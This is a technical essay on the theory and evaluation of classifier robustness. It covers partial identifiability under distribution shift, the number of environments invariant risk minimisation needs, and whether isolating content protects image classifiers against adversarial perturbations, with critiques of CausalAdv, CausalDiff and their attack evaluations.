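Unlike the ambiguity in unlabelled images, this problem remains even for a learner that can measure shape and colour exactly.

If two images that differ only in colour, such as a grey elephant and its brown copy, must have the same label, then the second world, where the label follows colour, is impossible. A classifier that follows shape makes no errors in the first world. The designer rules out the second world by assuming that colour doesn't affect the label, since the same recoloured images could be produced in either world. If the label does follow colour, the classifier will be wrong about every image where shape and colour conflict, which is twice the error rate of a coin toss. Asking the annotators to label one brown elephant would provide evidence instead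 of an assumption.

However, pairs resolve the ambiguity only for features that differ within a pair. If the background also matches the shape in every training image, the bound of one half still applies to images where background and shape conflict.

### The best that any algorithm can guarantee

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, turn this kind of argument into a general framework. Let Θ be the set of all models that fit the training distributions, and let 𝓕_θ be the set of test distributions that could arise if θ were the true model. The worst-case robust risk of a predictor k is

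sup over θ in Θ of sup over F in 𝓕_θ of E_F[ℓ(y, k(x))].

The inner part is the ordinary robust risk, which we could compute if we knew the true model. The outer part takes the largest such risk over all models consistent with the data. The minimum of this worst-case risk over all predictors is the best guarantee any algorithm can achieve, even with unlimited data from the training environments. In the example with two worlds, Θ has two members, and the minimum on conflicting images is one half.

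We can know a classifier's robust risk without knowing the true model. If shape and colour agree in every test image, as they do in training, each classifier has the same risk under both models. The risk is uncertain only if a shift gives the classifier different risks under the remaining models.

### Seen and unseen directions

Kostin and colleagues work out these quantities for a linear model with a numerical target:

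x = a + η

y = βᵀx + ξ

Here a is a shift whose distribution changes between environments, while the coefficients β and the distribution of the noise (η, ξ) stay fixed. The two noise terms may depend on each other, for instance because a hidden cause affects both x and y, so a correlation between x and y need not reflect β. One training environment has no shift and serves as a reference.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have independent noise of variance 1, and x₂ has a covariance of 0.5 with y in the reference environment. The true coefficient β₂ could be 0.5 with no hidden cause, 0 with a hidden cause that produces the whole covariance, or −1 with a hidden cause that contributes 1.5. All three models fit equally well as long as nothing shifts x₂. But if another environment raises x₁ by 2 on average, y rises by 2β₁ on average, so we can calculate β₁.

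In general, the data determine β only along the directions in which the training environments shift the mean or variance of x. These are the seen directions, and the unseen directions are those perpendicular to all of them.

Now suppose a test environment shifts x₂ by an amount a₂. The target moves by β₂a₂, and a predictor with weight w₂ moves by w₂a₂, so the shift adds (β₂ − w₂)²a₂² to the squared error. Since β₂ could be anything, the worst case is infinite unless we limit it. Kostin and colleagues assume that the length of β is at most C. If β^S is the part of β that the data identify, the rest has a length of at most

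C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²).

For example, if C is 1.25 and the identified part has a length of 0.75, then C_ker is 1.

### The theorem, term by term

Theorem 3.1 gives the worst-case robust risk of a linear predictor with weights w:

γ′(C_ker + ‖Rᵀw‖)² + γ(β^S − w)ᵀM(β^S − w) + R₀(w)

The last term, R₀(w), is the ordinary risk in the reference environment.

The middle term is the risk added by shifts in seen directions. The matrix M describes those directions, and γ is the strength of the shifts. If M is 1 in the x₁ direction, γ is 100, and the weight on x₁ differs from β₁ by 0.1, this term is 100 × 0.1² = 1. A predictor can make this term zero by matching β^S, so the best achievable risk levels off as seen shifts grow.

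The first term is the error due to shifts in unseen directions. Here γ′ is the strength of these shifts, the columns of R are the unseen directions that may shift, and ‖Rᵀw‖ is the size of the predictor's weight on them. In the example, this term is the largest value of γ′(β₂ − w₂)² when β₂ lies between −C_ker and C_ker. The worst β₂ has size C_ker and the opposite sign to w₂, so the term equals γ′(C_ker + |w₂|)².

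Suppose that C_ker is 1 and γ′ is 4. The penalty is 4 × 1² = 4 if the classifier ignores the unseen direction and 4 × 1.5² = 9 if it gives that direction a weight of 0.5. Using the direction therefore helps only if it lowers the rest of the risk by more than 5. In the example, ordinary least squares would give x₂ a weight of 0.5, but this reduces the reference risk by only 0.25.

Smaller shifts call for a compromise. When γ′ is below 0.5, the best weight on x₂ in the example is (0.5 − γ′)/(1 + γ′). It falls from 0.5 with no unseen shift to 0.36 at γ′ = 0.1 and 0.20 at γ′ = 0.25, and it is zero from γ′ = 0.5 onwards. The theorem gives a general threshold above which the best predictor puts no weight on the unseen directions:

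γ′ ≥ (κ + 1)‖RRᵀΣ‖/C_ker

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of η. ‖RRᵀΣ‖ measures how strongly the unseen directions covary with the part of y that β^S leaves unexplained. In the example, the formula gives 1, twice the exact value, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Above the threshold, the minimum worst-case robust risk is γ′C_ker² plus an amount that does not depend on γ′. No algorithm can avoid this linear growth. For very small unseen shifts the minimum rises more steeply, at a rate of 2.25 per unit of γ′ in the example, because the best predictor still uses x₂. (As printed, the theorem's limit for small shifts divides the whole risk by γ′, which would give infinity, but the proof supports a statement about the slope.)

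Ignoring an unseen direction is optimal because the bound on β is the same for positive and negative values. If we knew that β₂ lay between 0 and 1, giving x₂ a weight of 0.5 would lead to a loss of at most 4 × 0.5² = 1, while ignoring x₂ could lead to a loss of 4. So a little outside knowledge about an unidentified effect can make it better to use that direction than to ignore it.

### Simulations and gene expression

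Kostin and colleagues compare the predictor that minimises this risk with two existing methods, ordinary least squares and anchor regression. Ordinary least squares pools the training data. Anchor regression protects against shifts in the seen directions, up to a chosen strength, but not against shifts in new ones. In the example above, both methods give x₂ a weight of 0.5, so both incur the loss of 9.

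The simulations had 15 inputs and seven training environments. Six environments shifted the mean in random directions, which left nine directions unseen. The researchers chose the true coefficients in the unseen directions to be as harmful as possible. In one test, they strengthened the shifts in the seen directions. In the other, they held those shifts at a fixed strength and added growing shifts in two unseen directions, and the new predictor's error stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. This result confirms the calculation more than its practical value, because the data came from the assumed model and the predictor was given the true strength of the unseen shifts.

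The real-data study used measurements of gene activity in single cells, some from experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. For each of 28 genes, the task was to predict its activity from that of the three genes most strongly correlated with it. Each training set combined 10,691 cells with no intervention and 20 cells in which the experimenters had suppressed one of the three predictor genes. In the test sets, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from experiments on the other two predictor genes, and the training data included no such experiments. The comparison added DRIG, a relative of anchor regression that also handles changes in variance, and invariant causal prediction, which looks for inputs with a stable relation to the target.

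| Data | Test shifts in seen directions only | Some test shifts in unseen directions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Errors of anchor regression and the new predictor stay flat; least squares gets steadily worse | All errors grow; the new predictor's grows much more slowly than the other two |
| Gene expression | Anchor regression and DRIG do best | The new predictor does best; anchor regression and DRIG do worse than least squares |

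In the gene study, the new predictor's advantage over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unseen shifts. Its error stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably.

One possible reason a method designed for robustness does worse than least squares is that protecting against a seen shift can move weight onto a direction in which no shift has been seen. Suppose a hidden cause H determines y, and x₁ and x₂ each equal H plus independent noise, where H and both noise terms have variance 1. Least squares gives each input a weight of one third. If we see that shifting x₁ has no effect on y, strong protection against that shift reduces the weight on x₁ to zero and raises the weight on x₂ to one half. With C_ker = 1 and γ′ = 4, the penalty for unseen shifts rises from 7.1 to 9.

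The gene study is encouraging because its data were measured in cells, not generated from the linear model. But the results are averages over small prediction problems, and the researchers fixed C_ker at 1.0 with no way to check that value. Their penalty also shrinks the weights on two of the three inputs, and shrinkage in general often helps when test data differ from training data. A comparison with ridge regression, which shrinks all weights, would show how much of the gain comes from knowing which directions are unseen.

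### How many environments does invariant risk minimisation need?

Researchers who train classifiers on several environments usually hope to identify the invariant part completely. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. The idea is that style relates to the label differently in each environment, so if the representation contained style, no single classifier could be optimal in all of them.

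*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out when this succeeds. In its model, the label y is 1 or −1. The content features are normally distributed around yμ_c, and the d_e style features around yμ_e, where μ_e changes between environments. The paper proves the following for a linear mixing function and E training environments with unlimited data.

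- **If E > d_e**, any linear representation that satisfies the IRM condition and is of some use for prediction contains no style, apart from degenerate cases.
- **If E ≤ d_e** and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the condition, contains style, and has a lower risk than the best content-only classifier.

With 100 style features, IRM therefore needs at least 101 environments.

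For example, suppose two style features each have variance 1, and their means for the positive class are (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum divided by √2 looks invariant because it has a mean of 2.1 and a variance of 1 in both environments. If there is also a content feature with mean 1 and variance 1, a classifier that uses content alone is right 84% of the time. Adding the scaled sum raises accuracy to 99% in both environments, so IRM selects the combination. If the style means later become (−1, −2), the combination's accuracy falls to about 7%, while content alone still gives 84%. A third training environment with style means (3, 1) would have shown that the scaled sum is not invariant, since its mean there is 2.8.

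In general, a false invariant must satisfy one equation per environment and has d_e adjustable numbers. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a classifier using only style can satisfy the IRM condition and beat the content-only classifier in every training environment where style is informative enough.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* includes a theorem that requires even more environments, in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation matrix. It calls this requirement pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments. For instance, the coloured digits have one style variable (d_e = 1), so two environments are more than d_e, although the binary colours don't fit the Gaussian model exactly.

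#### When the representation is nonlinear

Having enough training environments no longer ensures a robust classifier if the representation can be nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that returns only content when the style features are close to those of a training environment, and returns both content and style otherwise. A classifier built on this representation matches the content-only classifier on almost all training inputs, so IRM's penalty is tiny. With 100 style features, one version of the construction differs from the content-only classifier on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a new environment whose style is far enough from all the training environments, the classifier behaves like one from ordinary training on nearly every input. If the relation between style and label has also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong more than about 97%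 of the time.

This is a more elaborate version of an encoder that leaks style only beyond the training range. The theorem shows that the IRM objective can't rule out such a representation, but it doesn't show that a network would learn one. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to several alternatives to IRM and conclude that these methods improve on ordinary training only if the training environments cover the range of possible styles. In that case, ordinary training should do well too.

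Later work found a separate problem with IRM in practice. The exact IRM condition is hard to optimise, so the usual version checks only whether multiplying the classifier's score by a constant would reduce the loss in some environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) studies a case with one content bit and one style bit, where two environments are enough to determine all the invariant predictors. The practical version still fails in this case because it also accepts predictors that are not invariant, and adding more environments would not solve this problem.

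### Classifiers and nonlinear models

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025), which Kostin and colleagues cite as concurrent work, presents a framework that applies directly to classifiers. The framework starts from a causal diagram and a list of the mechanisms that may differ between the training domains and the new one. Among the causal models consistent with the diagram and the training data, it then searches for the one that gives a classifier its highest error in the new domain. Kostin and colleagues limit the size of a shift, whereas this framework specifies which mechanisms can change and allows them to change in any way.

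When variables have finitely many values, the search covers every possibility. A binary variable with one binary cause can respond in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to its cause, or the opposite of its cause. Any mechanism is a random choice among these four, so the unknowns are a finite list of probabilities. In a small example with one binary input, a classifier has errors of about 11% and 6% in two training domains. The new domain shares one mechanism with each, and the classifier's worst possible error there is about 18%.

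For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues represent the mechanisms with neural networks and search by gradient descent. One of their examples shows that the best robust classifier need not use the causes of the label. Ten binary variables determine the label, except that a hidden disturbance flips it 20% of the time. A variable w reveals the disturbance almost perfectly in training, but its mechanism may change. Another variable, z, equals the label 90% of the time and w otherwise, and its mechanism is fixed. A classifier that uses only the ten causes has an error of 20% in every domain. Adding w reduces the error to between 1% and 4% in training, but the search found a new domain in which it is 90%. For a classifier that uses only z, the worst error the search found was 5%.

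The true worst-case risks seem to be about 100% and 10%, when the new mechanisms make w as misleading as possible. So z is still better than the causes, but the search underestimated both risks. An upper bound from such a search is reliable only if the optimisation finds the worst model.

They also computed worst-case errors for the coloured digits, allowing any relation between colour and label. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for a method that minimises the largest error over the training domains, and 65% for IRM. All three are worse than random guessing and far worse than the 25% error of a classifier that uses only shape.

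Jalaldoust and colleagues also propose an algorithm that alternates between finding the worst domain for the current classifier and retraining on all the domains found so far. On the digits, the first domain it found had almost every digit of one class in green. The retrained classifier relied on colour, so the next domain had the colours reversed, and only a classifier that ignored colour could do well on both. They prove that, with unlimited data, the algorithm reaches the best worst-case risk if each step finds its optimum. The guarantee also depends on the diagram, in which someone has to mark colour as changeable, the same kind of declaration that the designer of colour-changing pairs makes.

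*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) models the data with hidden factors, some invariant and some unstable. It covers linear and logistic regression, and for logistic regression it measures performance by the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. Without extra supervision to show which unstable factors are useful, using any information from them gives strictly worse predictions in the worst case than using the invariant factors alone. This matches the recommendation from Theorem 3.1 for large unseen shifts.

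Other recent extensions do not address the unseen directions. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) first recovers hidden variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) and then fits a robust linear predictor to them. Its guarantee covers a set of perturbations under one true model, not under every model that fits the data. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) uses linear predictors and protects against shifts along the directions in which two training environments differ.

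Theorem 3.1 applies to content and style in images only by analogy. Seen directions correspond to the style changes that the pairs or domains include, and unseen directions to those they leave out, such as changes in camera height. But the theorem assumes squared error, a numerical target that is linear in the inputs, and shifts that add to the inputs independently of the noise. Recolouring an elephant doesn't add the same vector to every photograph, and a photograph's class isn't a linear function of its pixels.

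Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to linear shifts in a hidden space of lower dimension. Their analysis could apply to an encoder's output if the encoder recovered the hidden variables up to an affine map, on both training and test images, and those variables followed the linear model. Block identification does not guarantee an affine map, because it allows any invertible distortion of the content. The bound from the two worlds needs none of these assumptions, so it applies directly to images.

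## Does isolating content protect against small adversarial perturbations?

An encoder can isolate content perfectly and still give a completely different output after a change too small for a person to notice. A content-only classifier has the same expected loss under every style intervention, but style interventions only produce images on the data manifold. A norm-bounded perturbation only has to stay within a size limit, epsilon, so it can leave the manifold. Even on the manifold, the identifiability theorems don't limit how sharply the encoder's output can change.

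### Directions that the data never use

Suppose an image consists of three numbers and the mixing function is f(c, s) = (c, s, 0). Every possible image then has x₃ = 0. Take the encoder

g(x) = x₁ + 100·x₃.

On every image that f can produce, g returns exactly c. Its alignment loss is zero, no style leaks into its output, and it identifies the content perfectly. But if an attacker adds 0.03 to x₃, the output rises by 3.

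Suppose c is a standard normal variable, the label is the sign of c, and a classifier predicts the label from the sign of g. The classifier makes no mistakes on unperturbed images. An attacker with a budget of 0.03 can reverse its prediction whenever c is between −3 and 3, which is the case for 99.7% of images. If the encoder were g(x) = x₁, the same attacker could reverse the prediction for only 2.4% of images.

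We can't distinguish these two encoders with more data, because they give the same output on every image. They also have the same entropy and the same robust risk over style interventions. Ordinary training may not remove the weight on x₃ either. Gradient descent on a linear encoder changes the weights by a combination of training images, all of which have x₃ = 0, so this weight keeps its starting value unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it.

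A weight of 100 is extreme, but many small weights can have the same effect. Almost all of the roughly 150,000 colour values in each rendered image of a teapot or hare are free in this way. Suppose an encoder has a weight of 0.001 on each of 150,000 unused coordinates. An attacker who changes each coordinate by 8/255, or about 0.03, can move the output by 4.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.01, so a test with random noise would not reveal the problem.

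The choice of norm determines which perturbations count as small. An ℓ∞ bound limits the largest change to any one pixel value, so an attacker can change every value by the maximum amount at once. A bound of 8/255, which is common in tests on small photographs, allows each value to change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ₂ bound instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

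### Steep encoders

Block identification also allows the function h in ĉ = h(c) to be very steep. This does no harm if the classifier inverts h exactly, but in practice a learning algorithm places its decision boundary in the space of ĉ, where distances may differ greatly from distances in content.

For example, suppose that content ranges from −2 to 2, but people have labelled only clear cases. Class A has content below −1 and class B has content above 1. Let h(c) equal c up to −1, climb by 10 between −1 and −0.99, and then continue with a slope of 1. A max-margin classifier puts its boundary halfway between the two classes in ĉ, at about 5, which corresponds to a content of −0.994. An image of class A with a content of −1 therefore crosses the boundary after a change in content of only 0.006. If the encoder had returned c itself, crossing the boundary would have required a change of 1.

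When there is only one content variable, the entropy term in the paired-view theorem prevents an arbitrary jump like this, because the output must be the percentile of the content. With two content variables, the term doesn't limit how fast the output changes with the content. For example, the earlier h rotated each position about the origin by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. If that angle is made 100 times as large, the distribution and its entropy stay the same, but moving a point outwards by 0.03 rotates its output by a further 3 radians, almost to the opposite side of the circle.

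Sometimes no encoder can avoid the problem. If f(c, s) = (0.01c, s, 0), increasing x₁ by 0.03 turns an image with content 0 into one with content 3. The perturbation has changed the content itself, so an encoder that recovers content has to respond to it.

### When a robust representation gives a robust classifier

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, work out how an encoder's sensitivity affects a linear classifier trained on its output. Let the score for class j be W_j·g(x), and let y be the class with the highest score. The prediction can't change under a perturbation δ if

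‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ min over j ≠ y of |W_y·g(x) − W_j·g(x)| / ‖W_y − W_j‖.

The left side is how far the attack moves the representation, and the right side is the distance from the representation to the nearest decision boundary. In the example with three coordinates, these distances are 3 and |c|, so the condition guarantees robustness for only 0.3% of images. In general, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an attack may move the representation a long way parallel to the boundary.

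They also bound the average increase in loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, it is at most

2 · max over i of ‖W_i‖ · (average over images of the largest ‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖).

Nern and colleagues tested this with encoders that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and a linear classifier for CIFAR-10, the bound on the increase in loss was about 8.6, while the actual increase was 0.74. Penalizing the classifier's weights halved the largest weight norm and reduced the actual increase to 0.46. Across six combinations of encoder and task, the bound was 12 to 55 times the actual increase, so it is valid but very loose.

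The encoder's robustness also depended on the images, so pretraining that makes an encoder stable on one dataset won't necessarily make it stable on another. Under attack, an ImageNet encoder's output moved by an average of 2.75 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, 15.7 on CIFAR-10, and 53.2 on small pictures of clothing. Almost no test images from CIFAR-10 or the clothing dataset met the condition for a guaranteed prediction.

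### The causal explanation of attacks

CausalAdv attributes adversarial examples to an association between style and label, rather than to unused directions. In its causal graph, style is independent of content, so style alone gives no information about the label. But both cause the image, and two independent causes can become associated once we know their common effect. Suppose the image is a single number, x = c + s, where c is content and s is style, and the label is the sign of c. If x = 1 and we learn that s = 3, we can infer that c = −2 and that the label is negative. Zhang, Gong and colleagues argue that networks fit this association, and that attackers find perturbations that change it.

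The association vanishes if the mixing function is invertible. In that case the image determines its style, and

P(y | x, s) = P(y | x).

Once we know the image, style adds no information about the label. The pair (c + s, s) is an invertible mixture of content c and style s, but the sum c + s alone is not. The explanation therefore requires either that images lose some information about content, as when a mug's handle is out of view, or that the network fits the data imperfectly and relies on style where it could have used content.

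Even when images lose information, the association doesn't explain why tiny perturbations succeed. If c and s are independent standard normal variables, the best prediction from c + s is the sign of that sum, and a perturbation of 0.03 changes the sign for fewer than 2% of images. A fragile classifier must also be steep or depend on unused directions.

The CausalAdv graph also fits the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues less well than Zhang, Gong and colleagues suggest. In that experiment, fragile features predicted the labels of new, unmodified images. In the graph, style is independent of the label, so features built only from style could not predict it. The fragile features would have to mix style with content, as c + s does.

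### What CausalAdv trains

The method builds on adversarial training, which searches during training for a perturbation e that raises the loss as much as possible within the budget, and then trains the network to classify x + e correctly. CausalAdv minimises the average of

CE(k(x + e), y) + γ·CE(k(x), y) + λ·[CE(q(ŝ(x + e)), y) + β·CE(q(ŝ(x)), y)],

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, k is the classifier, and q is a second classifier that predicts the label from an estimate of style, ŝ. The first two terms train k on perturbed and ordinary images. The terms in brackets train the relation between style and label to be the same on both.

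The method estimates style by taking a linear part of the network's internal representation that is uncorrelated with the part used for the label, and adding Gaussian noise. It uses no paired views or other data that would identify style. If λ and γ are zero, only the first term remains, which is standard adversarial training.

CausalAdv raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.6% with standard adversarial training to 51.6%, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. AutoAttack combines three gradient-based attacks with one that only queries the classifier's output. A second version of CausalAdv raised the accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 52.5% to 54.1%. Most of the robustness therefore comes from training on adversarial examples, and the treatment of style adds about two percentage points.

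CausalAdv improves robustness but lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In a smaller network, it raised accuracy under PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps to increase the loss, from 51.9% to 54.4%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 83.6% to 80.4%. CausalAdv also lost less robustness late in training. By the last checkpoint, accuracy under PGD had fallen to 46.4% with standard adversarial training and to 51.8% with CausalAdv.

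### Does adversarial training supply the missing pairs?

Someone could reply that adversarial training closes the gap in the theory, because an image and its perturbed copy form a pair with the same content. We could write the second view as

x̃ = f(c, s) + e

and treat the perturbation e as one more style variable. In the example with three coordinates, this works if the perturbations only affect x₃. Let the encoder be x₁ + k·x₃, and let x₃ change by 0.03 in either direction. The squared distance between the two representations is then (0.03k)², which is 9 for k = 100 and zero only for k = 0. The new pairs remove exactly the weight that the original data left free.

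But the paired-view theorem does not cover perturbations in every direction, because the enlarged mixing function is no longer invertible. For example, the image (0.03, 0, 0) could come from a content of 0.03 with no perturbation, or from a content of 0 with a perturbation of 0.03 along x₁.

The theorem also relies on an encoder that gives both views of every pair the same output and still spreads its outputs out. With perturbations in every direction, no such encoder exists. We can get from an image with a content of 0 to one with a content of 3 in 100 steps of 0.03. If no step changes the output, the two images have the same output, and by the same reasoning so do all the others. An encoder that keeps continuous content must therefore respond a little to small perturbations. A classifier's prediction, however, can stay constant within 0.03 of every image if images of different classes are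 always more than 0.06 apart.

The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution of pairs, in which the new style values fill a neighbourhood of the old ones. But an attacker computes the perturbation from the current encoder, and often from the label, so every training step changes the distribution of pairs. One advantage is that an output that stays fixed under the worst perturbation stays fixed under all the others in the budget. However, real attacks don't always find the worst perturbation, and the identifiability proof doesn't cover that case.

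Adversarial pairs cover only the kind of perturbation used to make them, much as augmentations cover only the styles they change. *CausalDiff* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations. Its accuracy was 70.9% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but 2.9% under StAdv, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

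### Adding an invariance penalty

Adversarial contrastive learning applies the same idea before any labels are available. It perturbs two augmented views of an image to make them as hard to match as possible, then trains the encoder to match them. *Enhancing Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Adversarial Invariant Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty that extends the one in ReLIC.

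For each augmentation, the encoder's similarities give the probability that the perturbed view matches the original image and the probability that it matches the augmented image before the perturbation. The penalty is the KL divergence between the products of these probabilities under two different augmentations. This trains the encoder to respond to an attack in the same way whichever augmentation preceded it. The full objective also includes ReLIC's penalty on ordinary images.

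The researchers pretrained the encoders with a budget of 8/255, froze them, and fitted a linear classifier on ordinary images. The table gives accuracy first without the two penalties and then with them. DynACL is a version of adversarial contrastive learning that gradually weakens the augmentations during training. STL-10 is another collection of small photographs.

| Pretraining | Test | No attack | AutoAttack |
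|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% → 80.0% | 37.4% → 38.9% |
| DynACL, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% → 78.1% | 45.1% → 45.2% |
| DynACL, STL-10 | STL-10 | 69.6% → 72.3% | 46.5% → 47.7% |
| Basic method, CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 56.5% → 61.9% | 25.4% → 28.0% |

The penalties always helped, but more without an attack than with one. For DynACL on CIFAR-10, they added 2.7 points without an attack and 0.1 points with one. Under severe corruptions such as noise and blur, they raised the basic method's accuracy from 62.8% to 64.3%. We would expect this pattern if invariance to augmentations mainly removed the influence of style, and training on perturbed images provided most of the protection against attacks. When Xu and colleagues retrained the whole network on adversarial examples for the final task, the difference the penalties made under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 shrank to less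 than half a point for both methods.

### Defences without adversarial training

A cleaner test of whether content protects against attacks would leave adversarial examples out of training. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) does this with a model called Deep CAMA, in which an image has three causes: its class, ordinary variation such as handwriting style, and a manipulation such as a shift or added noise. To classify an image, the model estimates how probable the image would be under each class, given likely values of the other two causes. It can also adapt to a new manipulation by using unlabelled test images to update only the parts of the network that represent manipulations.

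Deep CAMA, trained on ordinary handwritten digits, was considerably more accurate than a standard network under PGD and a one-step attack called FGSM. Adapting it to the perturbed images raised its accuracy by another 20 to 40 percentage points. But gradient-based attacks depend on the label and on the network under attack, and Zhang, Zhang and Li acknowledge that their design excludes such attacks. Deep CAMA's success on digits also did not carry over to natural photographs. In the later comparison by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, it classified only 32.2% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 3.4% under AutoAttack.

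In *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) limit how much information the representation keeps about the image and add noise to internal features. They also penalise differences across noise samples in the estimated effect of those features on the prediction. On handwritten digits, their method scored 81.1% under FGSM, compared with 78.3% for a network trained on PGD examples. But under 20 steps of PGD, their method scored 53.7% and adversarial training scored 69.8%. The gap under PGD was larger on pictures of clothing, where their method scored 14.1% and adversarial training scored 41.9%.

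#### How CausalDiff works

CausalDiff gives the strongest results of these methods. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise from them. The model has one code for the features that determine the label, corresponding to content, and another for everything else, corresponding to style. Training favours codes that jointly describe the image and a content code that predicts the label. It penalises information shared between the codes and limits how much they retain about the image.

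At test time, the method classifies an image in three steps.

1. It adjusts the pixels to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, a step called purification.
2. It searches for the content and style codes from which the model can best reconstruct the purified image.
3. It predicts the label from the content code alone.

Purification addresses the vulnerability caused by unused directions. In the example with three coordinates, perfect purification would set x₃ back to zero before the image reached the encoder, so the weight of 100 would have no effect. The search for codes may help similarly, because it explains the image through variables the generator can use.

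The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with and without these steps. The budgets are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ₂ and 0.05 for StAdv.

| Version | No attack | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ₂ | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purification and an ordinary classifier | 83.2% | 74.6% | 75.6% | 82.2% |
| Codes without purification | 91.2% | 69.1% | 85.0% | 91.2% |
| Full method | 90.2% | 83.0% | 86.3% | 89.8% |

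Under the ℓ∞ attack, each part alone was clearly worse than the combination. This is consistent with the idea that isolating content and returning to the manifold protect against different things. But it doesn't show that the content code contains only content, because the method has no paired views and its penalty on shared information can't rule out false solutions like the position that rotates with brightness, which is statistically independent of style but still changes when style does.

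An experiment with 2,000 artificial data points helps separate the effect of using two codes from that of generative modelling. Under a 100-step PGD attack, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 0% by an ℓ∞ budget of 1.2. At a budget of 6.4, a generative model with a single code was still 61.4% accurate, and one with separate codes was at least 71.8% accurate. Separating the codes helped, but generative modelling seems to have helped more.

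The method was less impressive on CIFAR-100. It scored 56.3% under AutoAttack, about three points higher than an earlier diffusion-based classifier (53.1%), but its accuracy without an attack was about 15 points lower (65.6% versus 80.5%).

### How hard did the researchers try to break them?

Accuracy under attack is only an upper estimate of robustness, since a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Defences can also appear strong because they make gradients uninformative, so an attack fails to find perturbations that exist. Researchers therefore try adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence.

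Zhang, Gong and colleagues added CausalAdv's own style terms to the loss that PGD maximises. This reduced accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running the ordinary PGD attack for 100 steps instead of 20 reduced it to 48.05%, so the adaptive attack was far from the strongest available. They also ran two checks for uninformative gradients. PGD did more damage than the one-step attack, and attacks with access to the network did more than attacks without it, as expected if the gradients are informative.

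Xu and colleagues apply their penalty only during training, so the network is an ordinary one at test time and AutoAttack can use its gradients directly. Their main results use AutoAttack but don't include an attack designed around the penalty. Deep CAMA's main adversarial tests used FGSM and PGD. A demanding test of its adaptation step would let the attacker anticipate how the network will change in response to the perturbed images.

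For CausalDiff, the attacker could compute gradients through purification, the search for codes and the final classifier, which makes the attack much stronger than one on the classifier alone. But CausalDiff draws random noise at test time, and the four attacks in the standard version of AutoAttack suit classifiers that give the same output every time. A second test, BPDA+EOT, averages gradients over 20 random draws and approximates those that are hard to compute. CausalDiff scored 88.5% in that test, higher than under AutoAttack.

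Other results in the same study suggest that BPDA+EOT was the weaker attack. DiffPure, an earlier purification method, scored 81.4% under BPDA+EOT but 53.1% under AutoAttack, with the same norm and budget. The StAdv attack may have failed to find a useful direction against CausalDiff. It reduced the accuracy of adversarially trained networks to 3–5%, but CausalDiff without purification scored 91.21% both with and without the attack.

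CausalDiff may also have been tested on a small sample. Its CIFAR-10 accuracies all match multiples of 1/512, which suggests 512 test images and a standard error of about 1.7 points for its 83.0% accuracy. That wouldn't explain its lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but its three-point lead on CIFAR-100 could be chance if that sample was the same size.

Results for the same method can also differ greatly between studies. In the CausalDiff comparison, the two versions of CausalAdv reach 24.4% and 8.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the original study reports 51.6% and 54.1%. The version that scored 8.8% also scored 75.6% under StAdv, an attack against which ordinary adversarial training almost always failed. The comparison may therefore have used networks that differed substantially from the original ones. All of these results date from 2020 to 2024, so they show how the idea developed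 rather than how well the best current defences perform.
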